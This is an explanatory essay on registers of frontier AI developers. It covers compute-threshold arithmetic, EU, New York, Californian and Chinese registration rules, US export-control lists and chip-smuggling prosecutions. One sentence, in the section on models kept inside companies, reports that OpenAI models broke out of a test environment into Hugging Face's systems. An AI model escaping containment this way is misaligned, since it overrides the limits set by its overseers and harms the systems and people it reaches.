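# Registers of frontier AI developers and how to protect them from false declarations

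## What a register of frontier AI developers is and what can go wrong with one

A register of frontier AI developers is a named body's list of the organisations training the most powerful AI models, with set facts about each. The word "frontier" has no agreed definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses it for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. Foundation models learn from very broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. Few organisations train frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten firms.

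Anyone who follows the news can name most of the few frontier AI developers, but a register may still be useful because the news carries mainly what the companies choose to announce. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what the makers of generative AI disclosed, and that the makers could only guess at what their rivals had. They proposed registering large models, as governments already register companies, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Lawmakers have since moved some way towards this proposal, with frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

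The most common use of such a register is inspection. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the US register of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins as one precedent for AI. Each organisation lists a responsible contact, the substances it handles and the people with access to them. Inspectors rely on the register to know which organisations to visit, and then confirm the information each has given.

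Officials also need to know whom to call when something goes wrong. New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) requires each large developer to name a point of contact and two substitutes. McKernon and colleagues write that national registers would help governments share information across borders during an emergency.

A register can also help establish who owes which duties. If a law requires large developers to report accidents, somebody has to be able to identify those developers and know where to serve legal papers on one that fails to report. Ordinary company registration already covers where to serve papers, because a company has to name an agent who accepts legal documents. A lawsuit or public enforcement action begins with delivery to that agent.

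### Companies or models

A register can list companies or models. New York's lists companies, and the state must publish the names of those that have filed. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date a list of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for roughly the frontier class (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.6*).

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models. If a developer guards an important algorithm badly and a foreign state steals it, none of the developer's models has changed, so rules that attach to models don't let the regulator address the lapse. Models also change too fast for a fixed description. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have escaped the compute test in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed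 later that month. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover any organisation that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, because the set of companies with such budgets changes slowly enough for legislators to follow.

Some tasks require a list of models, though, rather than a list of companies and their budgets. With a list of models, as McKernon and colleagues point out, officials can match an accident to the model involved or apply a rule to models with a particular ability. Customers can also check that the model they are offered is registered.

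In practice legislators mix the two. New York's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade. Californian and New York law call an organisation that trains such a model a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it also has yearly revenue above $500 million. Whether a company belongs on New York's list therefore depends on a model it trained, and anyone checking the list has to find out how many operations that training took.

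### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, as the relevant rule counts them. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU or 10^26 in California. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which people easily confuse with total FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, for example, mistakenly describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second.

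Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for it. Toner and Fist, summing up a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with ability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest models of the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold also spared small developers. Toner and Fist doubted that a compute threshold would work alone for long. The basic calculation is simple, though people dispute which operations to count.

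The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two standard ways of doing them. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. U stays well below 1 in a large training run because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

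Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia sells for training large models. In its worked examples the European Commission (2025) gives the H100 a peak of 989 TFLOP per second, or 989 trillion operations. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that, the whole cluster performs

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days and 10^26 takes about 293 days. A developer with this one cluster could cross the European threshold within a month and stay below the American ones for most of a year.

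The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the text forward through the model takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula suits dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

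The two estimates should roughly agree for the same training run, but they use different records. Chips and their hours of use leave traces with cloud companies, landlords and electricity suppliers, whereas the developer may be the only one who knows the number of parameters and training tokens. An outsider checking an entry will therefore usually have to start with the hardware.

### Four faults

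Imagine a company that has just finished the 29-day run, slightly overshot 10^25, and does business where that is the threshold.

A developer may file nothing, in which case the register looks the same as if the company did not exist. McKernon and colleagues mention two motives for not filing, the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation. A developer can also fail to file through an honest mistake, because most of the present rules rely on self-declaration, in which the developer judges whether the rule applies to it and then submits its own entry. Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to expose evaders, because scrupulous companies would sign up and the others would merit a closer look. That works only if officials learn of the others in some other way.

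The company may instead understate its utilisation, for example by reporting 30 per cent when the chips achieved 40. Its reported total then falls from just over 10^25 to about 7.5 × 10^24, under the threshold, although it has reported every chip and every hour truthfully. Toner and Fist compared this danger to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers split large payments to stay below that amount. Since an understated figure can take a developer off the register, it makes sense to use one word, underclaiming, for both staying off the register and reporting less compute or capability than one has.

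Overclaiming is the reverse, where a developer reports more than it has or claims a status it lacks. A company might do this because a place on a government's list of frontier developers could impress investors. The early proposals gave this little attention. McKernon and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information, excessive paperwork and developers who avoid reporting among the risks of a registry, but not developers who exaggerate. Yet checking false claims leaves a small office less time for other developers, and officials who believe inflated figures will misjudge how fast the field is moving.

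An entry can also have accurate figures but fail to identify who controls the developer. A company might train its models through a new subsidiary, rent the chips through another, and register only the first. An official who rings the listed number after an accident would then reach a shell company. The official needs to know the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the organisation. New York's form collects some of this information. Developers must give every name they do business under, and privately held developers must also list everyone who beneficially owns five per cent or more of the company.

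### Where the idea came from

The proposals for registration date from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Anderljung and colleagues, two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made registration and reporting one of three building blocks of regulation, alongside safety standards and the means to enforce them. They argued that regulators who do not understand a field aim at the wrong targets. Hadfield, one of the group, published a more concrete plan with Cuéllar and O'Reilly that July. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security would run the American registry. Developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's level would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the office. Nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its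 services, so customers would ask for proof of registration. Deceptive disclosure would lead at least to de-registration, which would shut the developer out of the market.

McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield worked the plan out in detail in September 2024. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, listing its parameters, training compute, data origins, security arrangements and any test results, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The government would run the registry, keep it confidential, and fine offenders a percentage of their annual turnover. It would not grant licences or set safety standards. The main pressure to register would again come from customers, who would have to verify that a model was on the list. This is a good way to catch missing entries, because any of a seller's many buyers can check. It does less about the other faults,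 since buyers cannot tell whether the compute figure in an entry is true, and a model that a company keeps for its own use has no buyers.

In these plans a government keeps the list and developers supply the facts, but other arrangements are possible. A register can be compiled in four ways. First, a regulator can keep the list and let developers enter themselves. New York has chosen this, and its portal opened on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), seven weeks after Spangler reported the responsible office's first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Second, the state can designate organisations, which means putting them on the list without their consent. Third, the list can be built from chip sellers' and cloud companies' reports of their largest customers. Fourth, independent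 researchers can compile it from public evidence. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that most of what regulators could then see of AI came from private efforts, though they thought these no substitute for official ones.

Others hold that no government should keep such a register. McKernon and colleagues evidently expected this objection, because they insist that their register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. A sceptic could reply that Hadfield and colleagues had, a year earlier, called registration a foundational step towards licensing wherever policymakers and the public see a need for it.

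## The case for developers declaring themselves to a regulator

Lawmakers have so far preferred to let developers register themselves. The EU, New York and California all leave it to the company to work out whether it has crossed the compute threshold. A company with something to hide is unlikely to come forward, but self-declaration still has advantages, the first of which is timing.

To train a model with 10^25 FLOP, a company has to secure thousands of chips beforehand and decide how long to run them, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before training begins. In its answers to developers' questions, the European Commission says it expects companies to estimate their total compute before the main run starts, because large runs need so much computing power reserved in advance. Outsiders know less about the size of a run. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented 10,000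 chips, but it may not know whether the customer is training one large model, training fifty small ones or running an existing model for its users. Journalists and researchers usually hear of a model when its developer releases it.

The developer may also be the only one who can tell whether a release is a new model or a version of an old one. Companies often retrain a model they have already released and sell the result under a new name. The Commission treats all versions that a company derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so counting product launches would give the wrong number of models. It concedes that outsiders may need "non-public technical details" to tell whether a release is new.

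There are also very few developers, perhaps five to ten in the United States. A regulator can telephone each of them, and would soon notice if a famous one had not filed. The small number matters because regulators have few staff. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. An office of that size can easily open a file on each company that writes in, whereas estimating the training compute of every large model in the world would require substantial research.

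A duty to declare also makes liability easier to establish. Suppose officials suspect that a company trained a very large model two years ago and told nobody. If the law requires a notice, they have to show only that the model crossed the threshold and that no notice arrived, whereas a law that requires only safe practice would have them prove that the company's practice was unsafe, which takes experts and a long argument. A company that filed a false figure is even more exposed, because it has made a dated, written statement that a cloud invoice or a former employee can later contradict. Filing a false figure also takes more accomplices than staying silent, because somebody inside the company has to calculate the figure and submit it.

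Most of this depends on evidence from other sources. Defenders of self-declaration can accept this and still argue that self-declaration is the cheapest way to list the honest companies and that it puts the others in breach of a simple rule.

A harder objection is that developers have a say in what the rule means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that companies still partly decide for themselves what "frontier" means. A numerical threshold leaves them less room for interpretation than a word would, but the developer still does the counting, and the Commission lets it choose the method.

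### The European notice

The EU places this duty on the "provider", which the AI Act defines as a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

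The provider first estimates its training compute. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. This requirement is in the Commission's text of *Article 52*, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026.

The company with 10,000 H100 chips, which needed 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, must give notice by day 14 if it settled on that plan the day training began. By then the model has received about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under half the threshold, and nobody can use it yet. A company that decides to extend a smaller run has two weeks from that decision, and one that passes the threshold because it miscalculated has two weeks from the day it does so.

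The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, usually a compute estimate and an explanation of how the provider reached it. Providers send it through EU SEND, a secure document platform. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must also use this platform to report serious incidents, and signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice use it to submit their safety frameworks. An official could therefore check whether a model's first notice is consistent with everything its developer later files about it.

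A provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments". It may succeed by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Good safeguards generally won't be enough, because in the Commission's view they reduce the risk to an acceptable level but don't remove it. The Commission may also consider test results that arrive after the notice, which is fair to a provider that had to file before it had a finished model to test.

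The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. This seems well designed, because a company with a large but mediocre model has a lawful way out of the duties and so less reason to fudge its calculations, while a company with a strong model gains no time by filing a weak argument.

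Where the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified, it can designate the model itself.

### Models that nobody has to declare

An honest provider can release a very large model today without filing anything. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so the Commission accepts that the grace period may cover a new release. A customer who sees a new product name and finds no notice for it can't tell whether the provider has broken the law.

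Models that stay inside the company are a more serious gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its definition of a provider depends on placing a general-purpose model on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that a model being tested internally may therefore escape the Act's duties, however dangerous it is. The author had in mind a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

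The Commission reads the Act more broadly than this. In its view, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least where the model is essential to a service the company sells in the EU, or where its use affects the rights of people there. This still conflicts somewhat with the two-week rule, which can require a notice in the middle of training, when no model is on the market. The two are most naturally reconciled if the duty covers models the company means to sell, and the Commission says elsewhere that providers must notify it of models "to be placed on the EU market". On that reading, a laboratory that trains a huge model purely for its own research has no notice to send, even though a declaration is most useful for models that outsiders cannot see. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that after the Hugging Face break-in Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur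 on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post.

### Enforcement, and the missing list

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under the procedural rules on EUR-Lex, it must share its preliminary findings with a provider and hear the provider's answer before imposing a fine.

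The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the Office very cooperative during the first year, but it now expected providers to have checked whether they met the criteria, drafted their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about the duties that apply only to them. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients.

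The Office must have had a working list of who makes systemic-risk models in order to send some companies an extra set of questions. It could have compiled the list from the notices, the news or both. Article 52(6) obliges the Commission to publish that list, apart from any trade secrets.

The Commission's pages give no sign that it has published a list of models. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list. Its instructions to providers explain where to send a notice, but not where the public can see which models are listed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a published list of more than 180 organisations, but these are signatories of a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. A list of models may exist elsewhere, but providers and customers would not find it where they would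 naturally look.

The absence matters because publication would let other people do some of the checking. For comparison, the same Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for these summaries when enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they found 39 and thought another 20 models should have had one, after excluding models whose deadline is in 2027. If they are right, about a third of the required summaries were missing.

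That figure is preliminary and depends on the researchers' own view of which models the duty covers. It also can't show how many providers have failed to notify the Commission, since a summary of training data takes much more work than a notice and reveals more to competitors. But a small research group was able to find the apparent gaps because compliant providers publish their summaries. No one outside the Commission can check for missing systemic-risk notices in this way.

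The Commission has instead opened channels through which employees, members of the public and companies that build on general-purpose models can report suspected breaches in confidence. An employee of a company that never filed could use these channels, but a rival or a researcher would first have to know that the company had not filed.

### New York's filing

New York's rule is stricter in form. Section 1428 of its General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the fees. The section is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then heavily amended.

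Each developer works out for itself whether it counts as large. The compute test covers even a training run that has only begun, and the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue from the previous calendar year. The law does not cover companies that only build on other people's models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that passes both tests files a statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or anything in the statement changes materially.

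The developer gives its trading names, three contacts, and the addresses of its headquarters and each of its New York offices. Under the ownership rules, as the New York State Senate publishes them, a private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the past five years, which makes it harder to hide an owner by moving shares just before filing. A listed company names only those who own 50 per cent or more. Few large listed companies have such an owner, so many will leave this part of the form blank.

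The statute's list of what a developer's statement must contain oddly leaves out training compute and revenue, which decide who has to file, as well as the names of the developer's models. The office can ask for more, since the statement must include any information it requires, and DWT stresses how broad its power to make rules is. Unless the office does ask, the New York register has no place for a compute figure, so a developer cannot understate its compute there and can only stay off the register by not filing. A company that wanted to look bigger than it is could also file, and the office would have no figure to check, though the company would have to pay a share of the office's costs.

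The fees may encourage companies that file to point out those that have not. The Department divides the cost of running the scheme among the large frontier developers. If six companies owed equal shares and one did not file, each of the other five would pay a fifth more. Companies that file are also better placed than most people to know who is training large models. But the same fees give each company a small reason not to file.

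Smaller frontier developers do not file. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still publish a report on each new model and tell the office of a serious safety incident within 72 hours. So some companies that must report urgently to the office will not be on its list, and officials will have no contact on file if one of them has an accident.

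A developer that fails to file a required statement can face two kinds of penalty. After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office may charge it $1,000 for each day without a statement, plus the fees it should have paid. Section 1428 says this is "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act. The Attorney General may also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), counts failure to file the disclosure statement among those violations. A company that stays off the register for a year therefore risks $365,000 from the office and as much as $1 million from the Attorney General, about $1.4 million in total, plus the unpaid fees. That may not deter the companies that have to file, since they all have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

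The Act seems to penalize false entries less heavily than missing ones. The only false statements Wiley lists as grounds for the larger penalties are those about a developer's safety framework, and it does not mention errors in the disclosure statement. DWT describes the larger penalties more loosely, as covering "inaccurate information". Under section 1428, the penalty of $1,000 a day runs for as long as the developer fails to correct the false information. The section does not specify whether the office should count from the day of filing or from the day it points out the error. If the count starts when the office points out the error, a company could file a false list of owners, correct it when challenged and pay almost nothing.

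### California, where nobody keeps a list

California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds as New York and many of the same definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from the final days of the bill's passage, describes the bill in 34 points, none of which is a requirement to keep a register.

A company that complies with the bill in effect declares that the bill applies to it. A large frontier developer must publish on its website a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, large or not, must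 publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days.

Anyone can therefore list California's large frontier developers by checking the websites of companies they have heard of. This works tolerably for well-known developers but misses unknown ones. The Office of Emergency Services will collect some names from the summaries it receives, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual incident report must be anonymized.

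SB 53 bans some false statements, but not false statements about how much compute a model used, which matter most to a register. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that wrongly says its model took fewer than 10^26 operations has made no statement about catastrophic risk. If the state could prove the true figure, it would have to act over the missing framework or report rather than the false figure. The rules also bind only frontier developers, so they don't cover a smaller company that publishes an ambitious framework to impress investors.

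Employees might fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law's disclosure rules, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The legislature removed contractors from this protection late in the process. An engineer who knows how many operations a training run took may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

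Another argument for self-declaration is that modest bills of this kind can pass. The governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024. SB 53 became law after its sponsors cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic, one of the developers it would bind, supported it. Dropping the audits was part of the compromise, but they would have been the best check on what developers say about themselves.

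### The federal scheme that came first

The US federal government required AI developers to report to it before any state did. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government if they were training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or if they acquired a very large computing cluster. California and New York later adopted the 10^26 figure.

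The Department of Commerce set out to make this a regular procedure. After a pilot survey of companies, its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft rule on 9 September 2024, which it announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The draft rule would have required developers to report what they were building, how they protected it from theft, and what they found when they tested it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The aim was to inform the government about technology that mattered for defence, much as the bureau's surveys of other industries already did.

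This would have told officials far more about the models than New York's form does. The owners of large clusters would have reported as well as the developers, which is a check that none of the present laws has. If a cluster could train a frontier model in a few months and nobody had reported training one there, an official could have asked what the cluster was for.

The scheme was never properly tried, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, while the rule was still a draft. The New York and California laws are harder to undo, since a governor alone cannot repeal them, but they are also vulnerable to changes in federal policy. A later order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.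 If a challenge overturned section 1428, American developers would still have to notify the European Commission of the largest models they sell in Europe.

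## The case for the state drawing up the list

The main argument for letting an authority compile the list is that a laboratory that has secretly trained a dangerous model gains nothing by telling a regulator. A penalty for silence deters it only if it expects to be found out. If officials can register a company without its consent, the company cannot stay off the register by keeping silent, and the duties that come with registration apply whether or not it cooperates.

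The state's power to draw up the list is useful even when companies are honest. A developer just below the threshold will tend to interpret anything unclear in the rule in its own favour, whereas an authority can interpret it the same way for everyone. The authority can also list a model for its capabilities, even if the model falls outside the compute rule, as o1-mini almost certainly would have.

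Governments already keep several lists of this kind. The European Commission can designate AI models, US officials name foreign companies that may not freely buy American technology, and China's internet regulator publishes the AI services it has accepted. A company that officials have never heard of can mostly carry on in Europe and America, but in China it can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the public.

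### Designation in Europe

Article 52 of the AI Act lets the European Commission designate models that nobody has notified. The Commission can also list a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel has to give reasons for suspecting that the model poses a concrete EU-wide risk.

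Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must weigh. Some concern size: the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, duration or energy use. Others concern ability, such as benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. The rest concern reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law.

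The mention of energy is useful in practice because, although an electricity bill doesn't show a model's parameter count, it can show that a company ran a very large cluster for two months, and the company doesn't hold the only copy of the bill. The criteria about users help only once a model is on sale.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation made under the wider power, but only after six months and with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the model on the list, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This suits a provider whose model has fallen behind the field, but one that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer and would have to go to the EU's courts.

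Designation should work well on a famous company that denies the rule applies to it. The Commission knows where the company is, can demand documents and can test the model. Designation works badly on an unknown company, because the criteria help officials judge a model but not find one. The scientific panel has much the same problem, because its members also learn of most models when they go on sale.

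### American lists of foreign buyers

The United States has much more practice at naming organisations against their will. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps end-user lists, which name organisations that may receive controlled goods and organisations that may not. The lists cover foreign buyers of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, rather than AI developers specifically. But the controlled goods include the advanced chips needed to train a frontier model, and BIS has had to deal with buyers who lie.

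The best-known example is the US Entity List. According to BIS, officials can list an organisation if they reasonably believe that it is involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. They don't have to show that it has broken any law. Sellers then need a licence to ship it the goods specified in its entry, and for many entries officials refuse licences by default.

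A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. Any of them can propose a name, and BIS's published procedure requires a vote within 30 days unless all agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so when four departments vote, three are needed to add a company and any one of the four can block its removal. A department that loses can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President. A listed company can write to the committee with its reasons for wanting to come off, and the committee has 30 days to answer, but BIS treats the answer as final. The committee must also review the list regularly and check whether each name and address is still right.

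The Unverified List covers buyers that officials know too little about. BIS carries out end-use checks before or after a sale to confirm that the buyer exists and that the goods are where they should be. *§ 744.15 Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* of the US federal regulations (eCFR) allows BIS to list a foreign buyer if the buyer can't account for the goods, if officials can't find or contact it, or if its government won't cooperate with the check. BIS (2024) explains that it may not have enough information in such cases to put the buyer on the Entity List.

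A buyer on the Unverified List can still buy many goods, but it must first sign a statement of who will use them, where and for what, and agree to cooperate with checks on its transactions of the past five years. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to move buyers onto the Unverified List, and from there to the Entity List, when their government keeps blocking checks. BIS takes buyers off the Unverified List after successful checks, and has removed 33 at once. So buyers have a clear way to get off the list, and officials can say publicly that they have been unable to verify a buyer. Neither the EU nor New York has a comparable status for an AI developer whose figures nobody has been able to check.

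The Validated End-User programme is a list of buyers that the government has approved in advance to receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. An applicant describes its owners, its sites and what it will do with the goods, and agrees to let US officials visit. In 2024 BIS opened the programme to data centres. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve a company and a majority vote to withdraw approval, which is the reverse of the rules for the Entity List. A single department can therefore keep a company off the Validated End-User list or on the Entity List.

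These lists have a gap in their coverage of American developers. When BIS widened the grounds for the Entity List, it said it would not use the new authority to add US persons (BIS, 2008), so the list could name a Chinese laboratory but not one in San Francisco. A federal register that officials could fill without developers' consent would need a new legal basis.

### China's filing system

China started earlier than the others and went further. Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in apps such as TikTok, require providers to file their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. This applies to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people. The government later extended the filing duty to software that generates text, images, voice or video, and then to generative AI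 services such as chatbots, according to a review of model registries by the research group Convergence Analysis (2024).

In practice the procedure for chatbots is much stricter than the ten-day rule. A provider must go through a security assessment and have its filing accepted before it opens the service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China then publishes the service's name and filing number, which the provider must display in its app or on its product page. App stores must also check filings, and a store that carries an unregistered chatbot is also at fault, so officials don't have to find these chatbots by themselves.

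The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 accepted generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, an increase of about one every two days. The total will be much higher by now. Even 302 is far more than the number of frontier developers in China, because the duty to register depends on what a service does and whom it reaches, with no compute threshold. Convergence Analysis judges that the registry serves mainly to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. An official who wanted to know which Chinese companies train the largest models would find most of them on the list, but would have to pick them out from several hundred entries.

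Developers still have to apply under China's filing rules, so this isn't designation in the strict sense. But a company that ignores New York's register can keep its customers unless officials find it and act, while a Chinese chatbot can't lawfully be offered to the public until it has been filed. The Chinese rules don't cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, however, so a Chinese laboratory with a secret model has no more reason to come forward than a European one.

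### Buyers under borrowed names

A list of names is useful only if the names lead to the right people. The trade in advanced chips is a good test of this because the buyers have money, the goods are valuable, and US rules have required a licence to send them to China since October 2022.

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. In the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that its owners used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Four people face charges. Two shipments carrying 400 A100 chips in total got through, and agents stopped two more, which contained ten supercomputers and 50 of the newer H200 chips. The A100 has a peak speed of about 312 TFLOP per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation 400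 of them would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, too long for anyone to have trained a frontier model on those chips alone.

Hao Global bought on a larger scale. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, founded the company in Texas in 2014 and left it idle for ten years. According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, it started buying chips in October 2024, operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. The Wire China identifies the seller as Lenovo. In eight months Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, with more than $50 million in funding from China. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025, which the Justice Department announced two months later in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The US attorney in charge said the company had "virtually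 no assets or resources" (KEDT 2025), which anyone who visited the office before accepting the order would have seen.

The same investigation led to charges against a New York businessman, whose workers allegedly peeled off Nvidia's labels and replaced them with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist. Prosecutors say others in the scheme obtained the chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence.

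In the largest case, the buyer was a working company with warehouses. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an unnamed firm in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in 2024 and 2025 from an American manufacturer, which press reports identify as Super Micro. The firm signed papers saying it would use the servers itself. Prosecutors allege that it repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks of April and May 2025.

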